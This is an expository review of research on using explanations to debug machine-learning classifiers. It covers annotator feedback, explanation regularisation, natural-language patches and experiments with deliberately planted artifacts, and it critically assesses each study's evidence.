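In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) studied people who train a model by labelling cases that it selects, usually those it is least certain about. They compared ordinary labelling with a version that also showed the model's prediction and a version that showed both the prediction and an explanation. The cases were tabular data rather than text.

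Explanations helped people match their trust to the model's quality and encouraged them to give feedback beyond labels. But explanations also increased mental effort, and people tended to anchor on the model's judgment, moving towards its answer instead of judging the case independently. Anchoring is a particular problem in debugging, since the person is there to supply knowledge the model lacks. People's responses also depended on their knowledge of the task, their experience with AI and how much they enjoy thinking hard.

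Ghai and colleagues also explain why lay people may find it difficult to correct numbers in a table. Most people can think of words that suggest an article is about baseball, but it is much harder to say how important each attribute of a job candidate should be compared with the others. This is a reason to be careful with feedback given as importance scores, but the problem may be smaller for text. In the email study by Kulesza and colleagues, people struggled more often to find the right word than to decide how far to move its bar.

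### The order in which people see mistakes

If early impressions affect later judgments, people's corrections could depend on which explanations they see first. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) describes evidence for this effect of early impressions from a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues. People who saw the system succeed early understood it better, but they also relied on it too much and made more mistakes themselves. People who saw errors early underestimated the system.

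That study used video, and its participants chose which items to inspect and could not correct anything. Pesenti and colleagues therefore designed two experiments that were closer to debugging, with 713 participants in all. Each blurred photograph showed one face and a box that supposedly explained why a classifier had detected the face. Participants had six seconds to confirm or move the box. The classifier was fictitious, and the researchers controlled every mistake.

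In the first experiment, 359 people checked a system's boxes on the same 40 photographs, and 60% of the boxes were in the right place. For one group, most of the mistakes came in the first half, so the share of correct boxes rose from 40% to 80%. A second group saw the reverse, and a third saw mistakes spread evenly. The researchers measured the quality of the corrections by how much of the correct area a participant's box covered. The three groups averaged 0.76, 0.76 and 0.75. They also rated the system's accuracy and trustworthiness almost identically.

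Seeing most of the mistakes early had one small effect. When the face was hard to see and the box was wrong, people in that group drew boxes that overlapped the wrong one by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other groups. The early mistakes seem to have made them slightly more suspicious, which helped in this case.

The second experiment, with 354 people, tested whether impressions carried over from one session to the next. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group. After a fake update, everyone saw the same second session, with 60% correct. The quality of corrections was 0.78 in all three groups. On wrong boxes alone, it ranged from 0.68 to 0.70, a difference the researchers caution may be noise.

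The difficulty of the photograph mattered far more than the order. In the first experiment, people covered 88% of the correct area on easy photographs and 62% on difficult ones. The experiments were large enough to probably detect small-to-medium effects, so order is unlikely to have a large effect on this task.

This is less certain for text. A face has one correct position, and people already know what a face looks like, but someone reading word explanations may have to learn what an artifact looks like as they go. An early post full of header words could therefore change how they read later ones. No one in these experiments faced that situation. Developers can easily guard against the problem by showing explanations in a random order and, if impressions might carry over between sessions, by recruiting different people for each session.

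## Experiments with simulated feedback and a few expert annotators

Collecting corrections from paid annotators is slow, and the corrections vary from one person to the next. Researchers who develop a new way of updating models therefore often simulate the feedback with a program. The program may reuse words that annotators marked years earlier, or it may supply corrections that the researchers already know because they introduced the mistakes themselves. If the model improves, that is good evidence that the update works when the feedback is good, but much weaker evidence that people would give such feedback, since people misread texts, get tired and disagree with each other.

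### Relabelling influential examples

Wrong labels are the easiest bug to simulate. Koh and Liang flipped the spam or not-spam labels of a random 10% of training emails and asked how many emails someone would have to check to repair the data.

Influence scores usually link a training example to a test example, but Koh and Liang assumed that no clean test data was available. They instead computed each email's influence on itself, which estimates how much worse the model would do on that email if it had not trained on it. A correctly labelled email usually resembles many others, so the model would classify it correctly anyway. An email with a flipped label has a different label from the emails it resembles, so the model can fit it only by training on it, and its score is high. The simulated checker started with the highest-scoring emails and corrected any wrong labels. This repaired the data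 faster than checking emails at random or starting with those the model fitted worst.

A real checker would also make mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 emails, 100 of them mislabelled, and the checker is wrong 5% of the time. Someone who reads all 1,000 misses 5 wrong labels and spoils 45 right ones, which leaves 50 wrong labels. If the ranking puts all 100 mislabelled emails among the first 200, a checker who stops there leaves only 10. A good ranking may therefore help a fallible person more than it helps the program in the simulation. But random flips are probably easier to fix than real labelling mistakes, which tend to occur on emails that are hard to judge, so the checker could easily repeat them.

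### Counterexamples

Relabelling cannot fix the newsgroup classifier, because its training posts have the right labels. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, propose a method that adds new training texts instead. They call it CAIPI, because it uses LIME and caipirinhas contain limes. It works in a loop:

1. Train the model on a few labelled posts.
2. Choose an unlabelled post, usually one the model is unsure about, and show the person the predicted class and LIME's explanation.
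3. If the class is wrong, the person corrects it. If the class is right but the explanation includes irrelevant words, the person marks those words.
4. For each marked word, make several copies of the post in which that word varies while the rest of the text and the label stay the same.
5. Add the post and its copies to the training data, retrain, and start again.

Someone who marks four words, with five copies for each, adds 20 posts to the training data.

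The copies work because they break the link between the marked word and the label. Take a linear classifier that has to score every atheism post at least 1, so that $w \cdot x + b \ge 1$, where $w$ holds the word weights. Suppose two copies, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both score exactly 1, and only $x_1$ contains the word "Posting". Subtracting one equation from the other gives

$$w \cdot (x_1 - x_2) = 0.$$

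The copies differ only in "Posting", so its weight must be zero. Most copies will not score exactly 1, so in practice they push the weight towards zero but don't guarantee that it reaches zero.

The clearest gain in accuracy was on pictures. Teso and Kersting used 70,000 pictures of clothing in ten classes, and each picture had a small patch in one corner. The patch's shade depended on the class in the training pictures and was random in the test pictures. A neural network trained on the training pictures alone got 48% of the test pictures right. Adding one counterexample per training picture raised this to 82%, and adding more raised it above 85%.

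Good feedback can fail because of the model. In another test, two rules about pixel colours fitted all the training pictures equally well, so labels alone could not determine which was right. Simulated corrections steered a linear classifier whose training favoured rules with few features towards the rule the researchers had chosen. They had little effect on a similar classifier trained without this bias, because it could keep using both rules.

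For text, Teso and Kersting used the atheism and Christianity posts, with headers and footers removed. A feature-selection program marked about a fifth of the words as relevant, and the simulated person rejected any other word that appeared in LIME's explanations. The explanations then matched the program's list better than they did without corrections. This is weak evidence of debugging, because a program that selects words for how well they predict the label may also select the names of frequent posters.

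The corrections in all these tests were correct and complete by design. The only live participants were 17 students, who watched a model learn from someone else's labels. When the model's explanations settled on the right rule, 65% of the students believed it had learned that rule, compared with 12% when the explanations stayed wrong. The students could evidently read the explanations, but nobody tested whether they could correct them.

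Varying a word in a text is also harder than recolouring a patch, since the result may be nonsense. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model to make such changes when checking whether a classifier relies on a suspected pattern. The language model must remove the pattern from a pair of sentences without changing how the sentences are related, and swapping in a near-synonym does not count. If a rewrite fails, the language model gets comments and tries again. Replacing "Posting" with "Posted" has the same problem as using a near-synonym, because a model trained on the edited text could learn to use the new word in the same way.

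### Explanation regularisation

Developers can also leave the data alone and change what training optimises. Explanation regularisation adds a penalty when the model's attributions differ from what people say they should be:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (a_i - t_i)^2.$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss for wrong predictions, $a_i$ is the attribution of word $i$, $t_i$ is its target, and $\lambda$ sets how much the explanation counts. If "Posting" has an attribution of 0.8 and a target of 0, its squared penalty is 0.64. Halving the attribution reduces the penalty to 0.16, so the loss falls most when training corrects the words whose attributions are furthest from their targets.

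*ER-Test* (Joshi, Chan and colleagues, 2022) compares six ways of measuring the distance. With absolute differences, the penalty for "Posting" would be 0.8, and halving the attribution would only halve the penalty. Another version only requires every important word to score higher than every unimportant one, which may be safer when people have marked some words wrongly.

Training requires recomputing the attributions at every step and working out how each of the model's weights affects them. LIME is impractical for this because it runs the model thousands of times per text. Researchers usually multiply each input by its gradient instead, which takes one extra pass through the network, or use attention weights, which determine how much the network draws on each word when it processes another.

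An earlier version by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) penalises the squared gradient for features that people have marked as irrelevant. In the invented classifier $f = 3a + e - 0.5c$, the gradient for the author's name is 3, so the penalty is 9. Reducing the weight to 1 reduces the penalty to 1. In a linear model, the gradient equals the weight, so the penalty directly targets the faulty weight. But a neural network can have a small gradient for the name at every training text and still rely on it.

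The targets can come from words that people mark in individual texts or from one list of words for the whole task. Joshi and colleagues tested both on two tasks and six datasets. The penalty made little difference on texts from the same source as the training data, but it could greatly improve results on texts from other sources, even when only a few examples had marked words. For the same annotation time, marking words improved results on texts from other sources more than labelling extra examples did.

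Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, call regularisation the dominant approach to learning from highlighted words. They found almost no studies that compared it with the alternatives. In one that did, regularisation slightly outperformed training a model to predict the highlighted words as a second task.

### XMD's results

*XMD* (Lee, Kadakia and colleagues, 2022) builds explanation regularisation into a web program. A user can open a single text, see which words influenced the prediction, and click a word to add it, which sets its target to 1, or remove it, which sets its target to 0. The user can also remove a word from a ranked list of the model's most important words overall, which sets its target to 0 in every text that contains it. The program then retrains the model, which the user can download.

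For their accuracy tests, Lee and colleagues trained a model on short film reviews and took the feedback from stored annotations of which words mattered, not from live users. They tested the model on other reviews from the same source and on data from three outside sources.

| Accuracy (%) | Same source | Amazon products | Yelp restaurants | Other film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 93.4 | 89.1 | 89.0 | 82.0 |
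| Squared penalty | 94.7 | 88.4 | 91.8 | 94.5 |
| Absolute penalty | 94.0 | 92.3 | 94.4 | 94.0 |

The increase from 82.0% to 94.5% is impressive, but the table gives single figures and doesn't show how much they vary between training runs.

The second test was on hate speech, where classifiers often treat the names of groups, such as "Muslims", as signs of hate regardless of context. The simulated user removed every word on a list of group names. Lee and colleagues applied the penalty to texts the original model had classified correctly, to texts it had misclassified, or to both.

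| Texts with the penalty | Type of penalty | Same source | HatEval | Gab Hate Corpus | Latent Hatred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 89.5 | 88.2 | 64.5 | 67.2 |
| Correctly classified | Squared | 89.2 | 90.1 | 62.3 | 67.9 |
| Correctly classified | Absolute | 89.1 | 90.1 | 59.3 | 64.9 |
| Wrongly classified | Squared | 88.9 | 86.3 | 67.9 | 70.3 |
| Wrongly classified | Absolute | 89.3 | 88.8 | 64.2 | 67.6 |
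| All | Squared | 90.0 | 88.4 | 63.8 | 67.0 |
| All | Absolute | 89.7 | 86.9 | 66.5 | 70.2 |

HatEval, the Gab Hate Corpus and Latent Hatred are collections from other sources. Eight of the 18 results on them are worse than with no penalty, including the fall from 64.5% to 59.3%. No version improved results on all three collections by more than a point. Lee and colleagues conclude that the framework improves performance on familiar and unfamiliar texts, which overstates the results in this table. A developer would have to choose a version without knowing which texts the model will be used on. Scores may have fallen because a group's name carries some information about whether a text attacks that group, so a target of zero trains the model to ignore too much.

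The study included two human annotators, both graduate students, who marked words in 50 texts. They took about 60 seconds per text with XMD and about 110 seconds when they marked words from scratch. Lee and colleagues then used these times to simulate what two annotators could achieve in a given period, and found that XMD's advantage was largest when the annotators had less than an hour. Two people are too few to establish that XMD saves time, and the times don't show whether the marks made with XMD were as good.

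### Whether the model adopts better reasons

The usual explanation for these gains is that the model learns to rely on the words people consider relevant, which helps it on unfamiliar texts. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested both claims in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*. They trained a similar network on the same short film reviews and repeated each experiment 15 times.

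On the other film reviews, where XMD had gained 12.5 points, average F1 rose only from 91.0 to 93.1. The scores without a penalty had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, so chance could explain the difference. A single run could have scored as low as XMD's starting point of 82.0%, though that would have been unusual. The gains on three other outside sources were all below one point. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the penalty mainly makes a run less likely to generalise badly.

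They then checked whether the model now relied on different words. The penalty acted on attention in the network's last layer, so they also computed attributions with methods that training had not optimised, including DecompX, which tracks each word's contribution through all the layers. In the table, a match of 100 means that every word people had marked ranks above every other word, and random scores would give 50.

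| Training | Match by last-layer attention | Match by DecompX | F1 on other film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 35.6 | 57.5 | 91.0 |
| Penalty on last-layer attention | 78.6 | 57.8 | 93.1 |
| Strict penalty on attention across layers | 63.2 | 81.3 | 89.6 |
| Strict penalty on input times gradient | 63.9 | 64.8 | 75.8 |

With the ordinary penalty, the attention scores become far more human-like, but the DecompX scores hardly change. The network can lower the penalty by adjusting its last layer while the layers below keep using the same words as before. A developer who checked the repair with the same attention scores would see much better explanations and wrongly conclude that the model now relied on different words.

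To force a real change, Ferreira and colleagues required the penalty to stay close to its lowest achievable value. This worked when the attributions covered the whole network, but the classifiers got worse. Across individual runs, a closer match with the words people marked did not predict a better score on unfamiliar reviews. These results come from one pre-trained model and one task, so they do not prove that better reasons never help. People may also leave useful words unmarked, and forcing the model to ignore those words would discard good evidence.

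Explanation regularisation seems to be better at making a model ignore a known artifact than at making it rely only on approved words. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, put "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. In the test reviews, one of the two words appeared at random. A classifier based on BERT got 50.0% of the test reviews right after ordinary training, no better than guessing, and 71.4% after training with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues.

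Ghitu and colleagues improved on this by replacing each suspicious word in a text with the word from a list of artifacts that produces the largest gradient, then applying the penalty to the altered text. Accuracy rose to 86.8%. In the group of reviews where the classifier did worst, accuracy was 0.1% after ordinary training, 64.7% with the older penalty and 83.0% with the new method.

Even here, some of the improvement credited to human feedback may come from weight decay, a general penalty on large weights that methods of this kind usually also include. In experiments on pictures of digits, Ghitu and colleagues found that accuracy with the older methods barely changed when they varied the share of training pictures with annotations, but changed a lot when they varied the weight decay. An experiment that compares a model trained with both the feedback penalty and weight decay to one trained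 with neither cannot separate their effects.

*Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) adds explanations to the training data as extra text instead of using them as targets for attributions. It fine-tuned a Mistral language model to rate naturalness, with or without explanations. Across two training sets and seven test sets, explanations reduced the average error in ten of the 14 comparisons and increased it in four. Lower error does not show that the model uses the reasons in the explanations.

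### Feedback with conditions

A person may object to a word only in certain contexts, which a single target for that word cannot express. In *Refining Language Models with Compositional Explanations*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2021) let annotators state the context. They wanted to adapt a trained classifier to unlabeled texts from a new source.

In one example, the classifier judges "They prove more distressing than attractive" positive and gives "distressing" a low score. The annotator labels the sentence negative, explains that a negative word comes immediately before "than" and a positive word immediately after it, and advises raising the negative word's score. A parser turns this explanation into a logical rule, using a lexicon of 301 common expressions. If the parser rejects the wording, the annotator has to rewrite the explanation or extend the lexicon, which is a lot to ask of an ordinary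 user.

The rule then applies to other unlabelled sentences. With strict matching, these must contain the same words in the same arrangement. Soft matching also accepts sentences such as "Self-flagellation is more depressing than entertaining", because the words have similar meanings. It allows some leeway on distance too. If the annotator specified a maximum distance of $d_0$ and the actual distance $d$ is larger, the match scores

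$$z = \max\left(1 - \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{d-d_0}{|d_0|+1}\right)^2,\; 0\right).$$

For a limit of two words and an actual distance of four, $z$ is about 0.89. If a second condition scores 0.8, the two together score $0.89 + 0.8 - 1 = 0.69$.

Finally, the classifier trains on the matched sentences, with penalties on the scores of single words and on interactions between words. Yao and colleagues tested this on three pairs of datasets for hate speech and sentiment. The method improved accuracy on the new source over the original classifier, and it also reduced bias against texts that mention particular groups. One explanation can affect many sentences, so annotators can correct more in the same time, but a mistaken explanation would also affect many sentences.

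Some bugs don't involve a particular word. For example, a model may treat overlap between two sentences as a sign that one follows from the other. *HILDIF* (Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) addresses such bugs by using training examples as explanations. For a given prediction, a person sees the training sentence pairs that influenced it most and judges how relevant they are. The method uses these judgments to create more training pairs, then trains BERT on the enlarged dataset. Zylberajch and colleagues report that this reduced the model's reliance on artifacts and helped it generalise. The task is harder than crossing out a word, because the person must compare two sentence pairs and decide whether the model could have learned something valid about one from the other.

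### Patches in ordinary language

Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, let a developer correct a model with a sentence such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". The model's original weights for the task do not need retraining for each new patch. For an input $x$, a patch with condition $c$ and consequence $q$ produces

$$\text{Fix}(x) = g(x,c)\, I(x,q) + \bigl(1 - g(x,c)\bigr) f(x).$$

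Here $f(x)$ is the original prediction, $g(x,c)$ is the estimated probability that the condition holds, and $I(x,q)$ is a new prediction that takes the consequence into account. Suppose the original model gives "The tacos were the bomb" a 0.3 probability of being positive, and the new prediction is 0.95. If $g$ is 0.9, the final prediction is $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.885$. For a review about the police finding a bomb, $g$ should be close to zero, which leaves the original prediction almost unchanged.

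The model has to learn in advance how to use patches. Murty and colleagues generated practice examples from templates and put invented words such as "wug" in some of them. The meanings of these words changed from one example to the next, so the model could get those examples right only by using the patch. The researchers then looked at 10 to 20 errors on a real task and wrote patches for the problems they found.

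| Test | Original model | Search-and-replace rules | Patch text added to the input | Patched model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews that mention stars | 93.1 | 92.7 | 90.8 | 94.5 |
| Reviews with slang such as "bomb" | 89.1 | 91.9 | 85.2 | 93.2 |
| The same slang words used literally | 100.0 | 88.1 | 70.1 | 100.0 |
| Clothing reviews | 89.6 | 90.0 | 88.3 | 90.1 |
| Whether two people are married (F1) | 65.5 | 61.0 | 65.7 | 72.9 |

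The literal uses are an important check, although there were only 67. A search-and-replace rule that turns every "bomb" into "good" can fix the slang, but it fails when the bomb is real. Ordinary retraining had a similar problem. It matched the patches on slang with 16 labelled examples, but with more training the model got worse at literal uses. On the star ratings and the marriage task, retraining needed over 100 labelled examples to match the patches.

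The marriage task required seven patches, and six of them lowered F1 when Murty and colleagues used them alone. For example, the patch with the rule that someone's daughter is not their spouse lowered it to about 50. Each patch also affected sentences where its condition was false. With all seven available, the model used only the patch that seemed to fit best, which was often a better choice. Even so, the chosen patch actually applied in only 72% of the predictions that changed from wrong to right, and the other corrections came from irrelevant patches.

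The developers were the researchers themselves, and on the marriage task they picked their 20 errors from the same benchmark they used for the final test. They worked from wrong answers, without any explanation of why the model had given them. The results therefore support written rules as feedback, but not the use of explanations to find bugs. The base model, T5, was poor at following a patch in its input. Current language models follow written instructions much better, so the special training may no longer be necessary for rules this simple.

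### Stored annotations and live people

In the XMD test on film reviews, the annotators had marked the important words without seeing any explanation from the model being repaired. Their feedback would have been the same if the program had displayed a misleading explanation, or none. This kind of experiment can measure how good feedback changes a model, but not debugging utility, because the explanation could not have helped or misled anyone. Someone using the program might have noticed a bug that the stored marks didn't cover, or accepted whatever the program highlighted, as some people seem to have done with the hockey emails.

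Collecting live feedback also takes more effort than looking up existing annotations. Hartmann and Sonntag cite a 2007 experiment in which annotators took twice as long to label a document when they also had to highlight their reasons. The researchers who ran it warned that impatient or careless annotators would produce poor highlights. Hartmann and Sonntag add that a person can choose the right label but be unable to give a valid reason, because explaining a decision takes deeper knowledge than making it.

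People also disagree with each other, as the crowd workers did about many of the words in the newsgroup posts. Stored annotations usually reduce these disagreements to a single answer before the experiment starts.

Ghitu and colleagues simulated some kinds of human error in image annotations by moving, shrinking or enlarging the areas marked as irrelevant. Shrinking these areas did little harm to their method. Enlarging them did the most, because the model then learned to ignore parts of the picture it needed. For text, the equivalent is probably crossing out too many words, which may do more harm than overlooking a few. Ghitu and colleagues recommend putting the quality of annotations before their quantity. They also caution that suppressing some artifacts can make a model rely more on others, as happened with the newsgroup classifier.

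## Tests with deliberately planted bugs

Simulated feedback can show that an update works when the diagnosis is right. Testing the diagnosis itself requires a model with a known bug, and the easiest way to get one is to plant the bug. Researchers add a shortcut to the training data and confirm that the trained model uses it. Then they check whether an explanation exposes the shortcut and whether people notice the shortcut when they see the explanation. None of the 15 studies that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni surveyed in 2021 had planted an artifact in text, and the best-known experiments of this kind use images.

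### Huskies and wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on only 20 photographs, which they chose so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier answered "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course then looked at ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. Ten trusted it, and 12 mentioned snow or the background. After they saw LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

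That is a large improvement, but the same students answered both times, and nobody looked at the photographs a second time without explanations. Some of the 13 students who changed their answer might have noticed the snow anyway. The two mistakes also made the bug easy to spot, which may be why nearly half the students found it unaided. Someone checking a real model would rarely have examples that show the bug so clearly.

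### Predictions or explanations

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues planted four bugs in image classifiers, covering their three categories of bug: contaminated data, a contaminated model and contaminated test inputs.

| Bug | How they planted it | What the attributions showed |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious background | Put all birds against sky and all dogs against bamboo | Emphasis on the background |
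| Wrong labels | Flipped 10% of the training labels | Almost the same highlights whether an image's label was right or wrong |
| Reset weights | Reset a trained network layer by layer, starting at the top | Hardly any change with several methods |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Gave pictures of clothing to models trained on other things | Highlights that often looked like those from a suitable model |

The background bug was certainly present, because the classifier correctly classified 97% of pictures showing sky or bamboo but no animal. Attributions exposed this bug but were little help in finding wrong labels, for which influence functions work better.

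The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw dog photographs with the predicted breeds and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. The maps came from three methods: plain gradients, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image. The median ratings for these methods, in that order, were 4, 3 and 4 for a sound model and 1, 1 and 2 for the model with wrong labels.

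The testers rejected the models with wrong labels, reset weights, and unfamiliar inputs mainly because they could see that the models predicted the wrong breeds, and the attributions had little influence on their decisions.

With the spurious background, the median ratings were 2, 3 and 2, but opinions varied widely. Most testers said that the maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. The testers saw that something was odd but were not sure that it mattered. People need an explanation most for this bug, because a model that relies on the background can still predict the right class. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may have relied on the predicted labels because the task was to recognise dog breeds, and might behave differently in a field they know nothing about.

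### Artifacts that nobody suspects

In the background experiment, the researchers knew which part of the picture to check, but a developer usually doesn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

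To confirm that a model had learned the artifact, they took images without it that the model did not assign to that class, $j$, and added the artifact:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl(f(x_{\text{with artifact}}) = j \,\big|\, f(x) \neq j\bigr).$$

If pasting the tag onto 100 such X-rays moves 90 of them into class $j$, the score is 0.9. The researchers treated models that scored above 0.85 as faulty. They also trained clean models, which scored below 0.1 for every class and every artifact. The clean models are an important check because a method that highlights the tag in every image would find all the planted tags without distinguishing faulty models from clean ones.

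The table shows how closely the attributions for images with the tag matched a map that highlights only the tag. A score of 1 means a perfect match.

| Method | Hand X-rays, faulty model | Hand X-rays, clean model | Dogs, faulty model | Dogs, clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
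| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

A developer who suspects the tag would find it highlighted in both the faulty model and the clean one, so the highlight alone is poor evidence that a model relies on the tag. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag better in the clean model than in the faulty one. The methods could not reliably reveal blurred backgrounds, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

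To test unknown artifacts, Adebayo and colleagues compared attributions from faulty and clean models on images that contained no artifact. They conclude that the methods give no warning. For three of the four methods, though, the two models' maps did look different, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. But a developer has no clean model for comparison, and the difference does not identify the artifact, a tag that isn't in the image.

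They also tested TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user has defined in advance. It detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms, but only when someone had thought to define them as concepts.

Two hundred people then rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5. The researchers warned half of the groups about possible spurious signals.

| Explanation | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
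|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

These ratings are medians. Explanations made people more cautious about the faulty model, but a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and hardly a rejection. People who saw influential training images gave the clean model the same rating, so the images did not help them tell the two models apart. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model.

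*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may detect unknown artifacts after all, and proposes a measure of this ability that works for every type of explanation. Artifacts may also be easier to detect in text than in these images, because a word as common as "Posting" soon turns up in explanations even if nobody suspected it.

### Planted words in text

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted artifacts in text to compare attribution methods. They inserted invented tokens, written #0 and #1, into copies of real texts and set the labels to match. They used three kinds of shortcut:

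- **Single token:** #0 means class 0 and #1 means class 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 determine the label only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

Natural shortcuts can also involve several words in a certain order. In a film review, "3 out of 10" reveals the verdict, but a 3 elsewhere in the text does not.

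The altered copies made the training data 20% larger. The researchers trained BERT and an LSTM on short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments, which the models had to classify as toxic or harmless. On test texts containing the shortcut, every model trained with the altered copies was at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on only the original data were 50% accurate, so the former must have learned the shortcut. Accuracy on ordinary test texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so the standard test would not have revealed the bug.

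The next table gives results for short film reviews. When one token is planted, the score is the share of texts in which that token ranks first. When two are planted, the score is the share of planted tokens that rank in the top two.

| Method | Model | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient length | LSTM | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
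| Gradient times input | BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | BERT | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME | BERT | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| LIME | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The best method for BERT is one of the worst for the LSTM on two-token shortcuts. Gradient times input works well on the LSTM but poorly on BERT. Explanation regularisation often uses gradient times input, so if these scores miss the shortcut, a developer could penalise the wrong words throughout the repair.

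Small technical choices also affect the results. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, so the token's gradient is also a list, which the method has to reduce to one score. If the gradient is $(3, -4)$, its length is $\sqrt{3^2 + (-4)^2} = 5$, but its average is only −0.5, because the positive and negative parts largely cancel out. On BERT, gradient length scored between 0.87 and 1.00 across all datasets and shortcuts, and the average scored between 0.34 and 0.46. For integrated gradients, the table uses BERT's mask token as the baseline, and switching to a baseline of zeros lowers the single-token score from 0.71 to 0.29.

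Gradient length is never negative, so it cannot show which class a word supports. No list of scores can show that the order of two tokens matters. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods may not be reliable. Still, testing an attribution method on one model and one simple shortcut clearly isn't enough to assume that it will work on another model or shortcut.

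### Highlighting words in the training data

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) combines word scores with influence scores. The method finds the training texts that most influenced a prediction, then highlights the words responsible for that influence, so readers don't have to guess what made a text influential. One version scores each word using $\nabla_{x_i} I$, which measures how the influence $I$ of training text $x_i$ would change if the word changed slightly.

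They first tried this on a natural artifact, the numerical ratings that some film reviewers include in their text. Replacing each rating $r$ with $10 - r$ changed 34% of a BERT classifier's predictions, so the model was using the ratings. Integrated gradients ranked a number among the top five words in 78% of the test reviews. The best combined method did so in 99%, but two other combinations did so in only 48% and 53%.

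For a user study, the researchers planted artifacts in film reviews. These were neutral adjectives, first names or pronouns that correlated with one sentiment in the training data but not in the test data. Nine graduate students who worked on language processing or machine learning looked for the artifacts. With each kind of explanation, a student saw ten reviews that the model had misclassified and could type in new texts to see how the model responded.

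| Explanation | Artifacts correctly identified | New texts tried | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Highlighted words in the test review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Highlighted words in influential training reviews | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Most students who saw only whole training reviews gave up early. The combined method worked best, but students using it still identified fewer than half of the artifacts, even though they had expertise, knew they were looking for particular words, and saw only reviews the model had got wrong. With nine participants, the difference between 31.6% and 47.0% could easily change in a larger study. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much students would have found just by trying out new texts.

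Choosing the ten reviews was itself a form of help. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the biggest caveat to their approach is that it needs a good set of test texts, because people can trace errors back to an artifact only if it causes errors in that set. The attribution method's settings also matter. In one of Bastings and colleagues' tests with single planted tokens, the method ranked the token first only 12% to 13% of the time, which they attribute to averaging the gradient.

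### Whether planted bugs resemble natural ones

Success on planted bugs might be weak evidence of success on natural ones, because no real review contains "#0" and a natural artifact seldom determines the label every time. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* proposes a collection of models with verified planted artifacts, or decoys, and describes what makes a good decoy.

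A decoy's coverage is the share of texts that contain it, and its productivity is the share of those texts that belong to their most common class. In the newsgroup data, "posting" had a coverage of 0.22 and a productivity of 0.99. Both numbers have to be high enough for the model to learn the decoy. The decoy should also look natural, because people don't need an explanation for something they can spot by reading the data.

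One earlier experiment failed this requirement because the researchers inserted "text" into positive film reviews and "video" into negative ones at random places, which produced phrases like "take text the movie to a higher level". The benchmark paper instead removes from the training data every negative sentence that contains "movie". The remaining sentences are all genuine, but "movie" occurs only in positive ones. On test sentences with that word, BERT's accuracy fell to 47.5%, about the same as guessing, although fewer than 3.3% of the sentences contained it.

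Such a decoy is also so rare that more than 70% of random ten-sentence samples would not contain it. Many experiments avoid this difficulty by showing people only examples that contain the bug, which makes explanations look more useful than they would be in practice.

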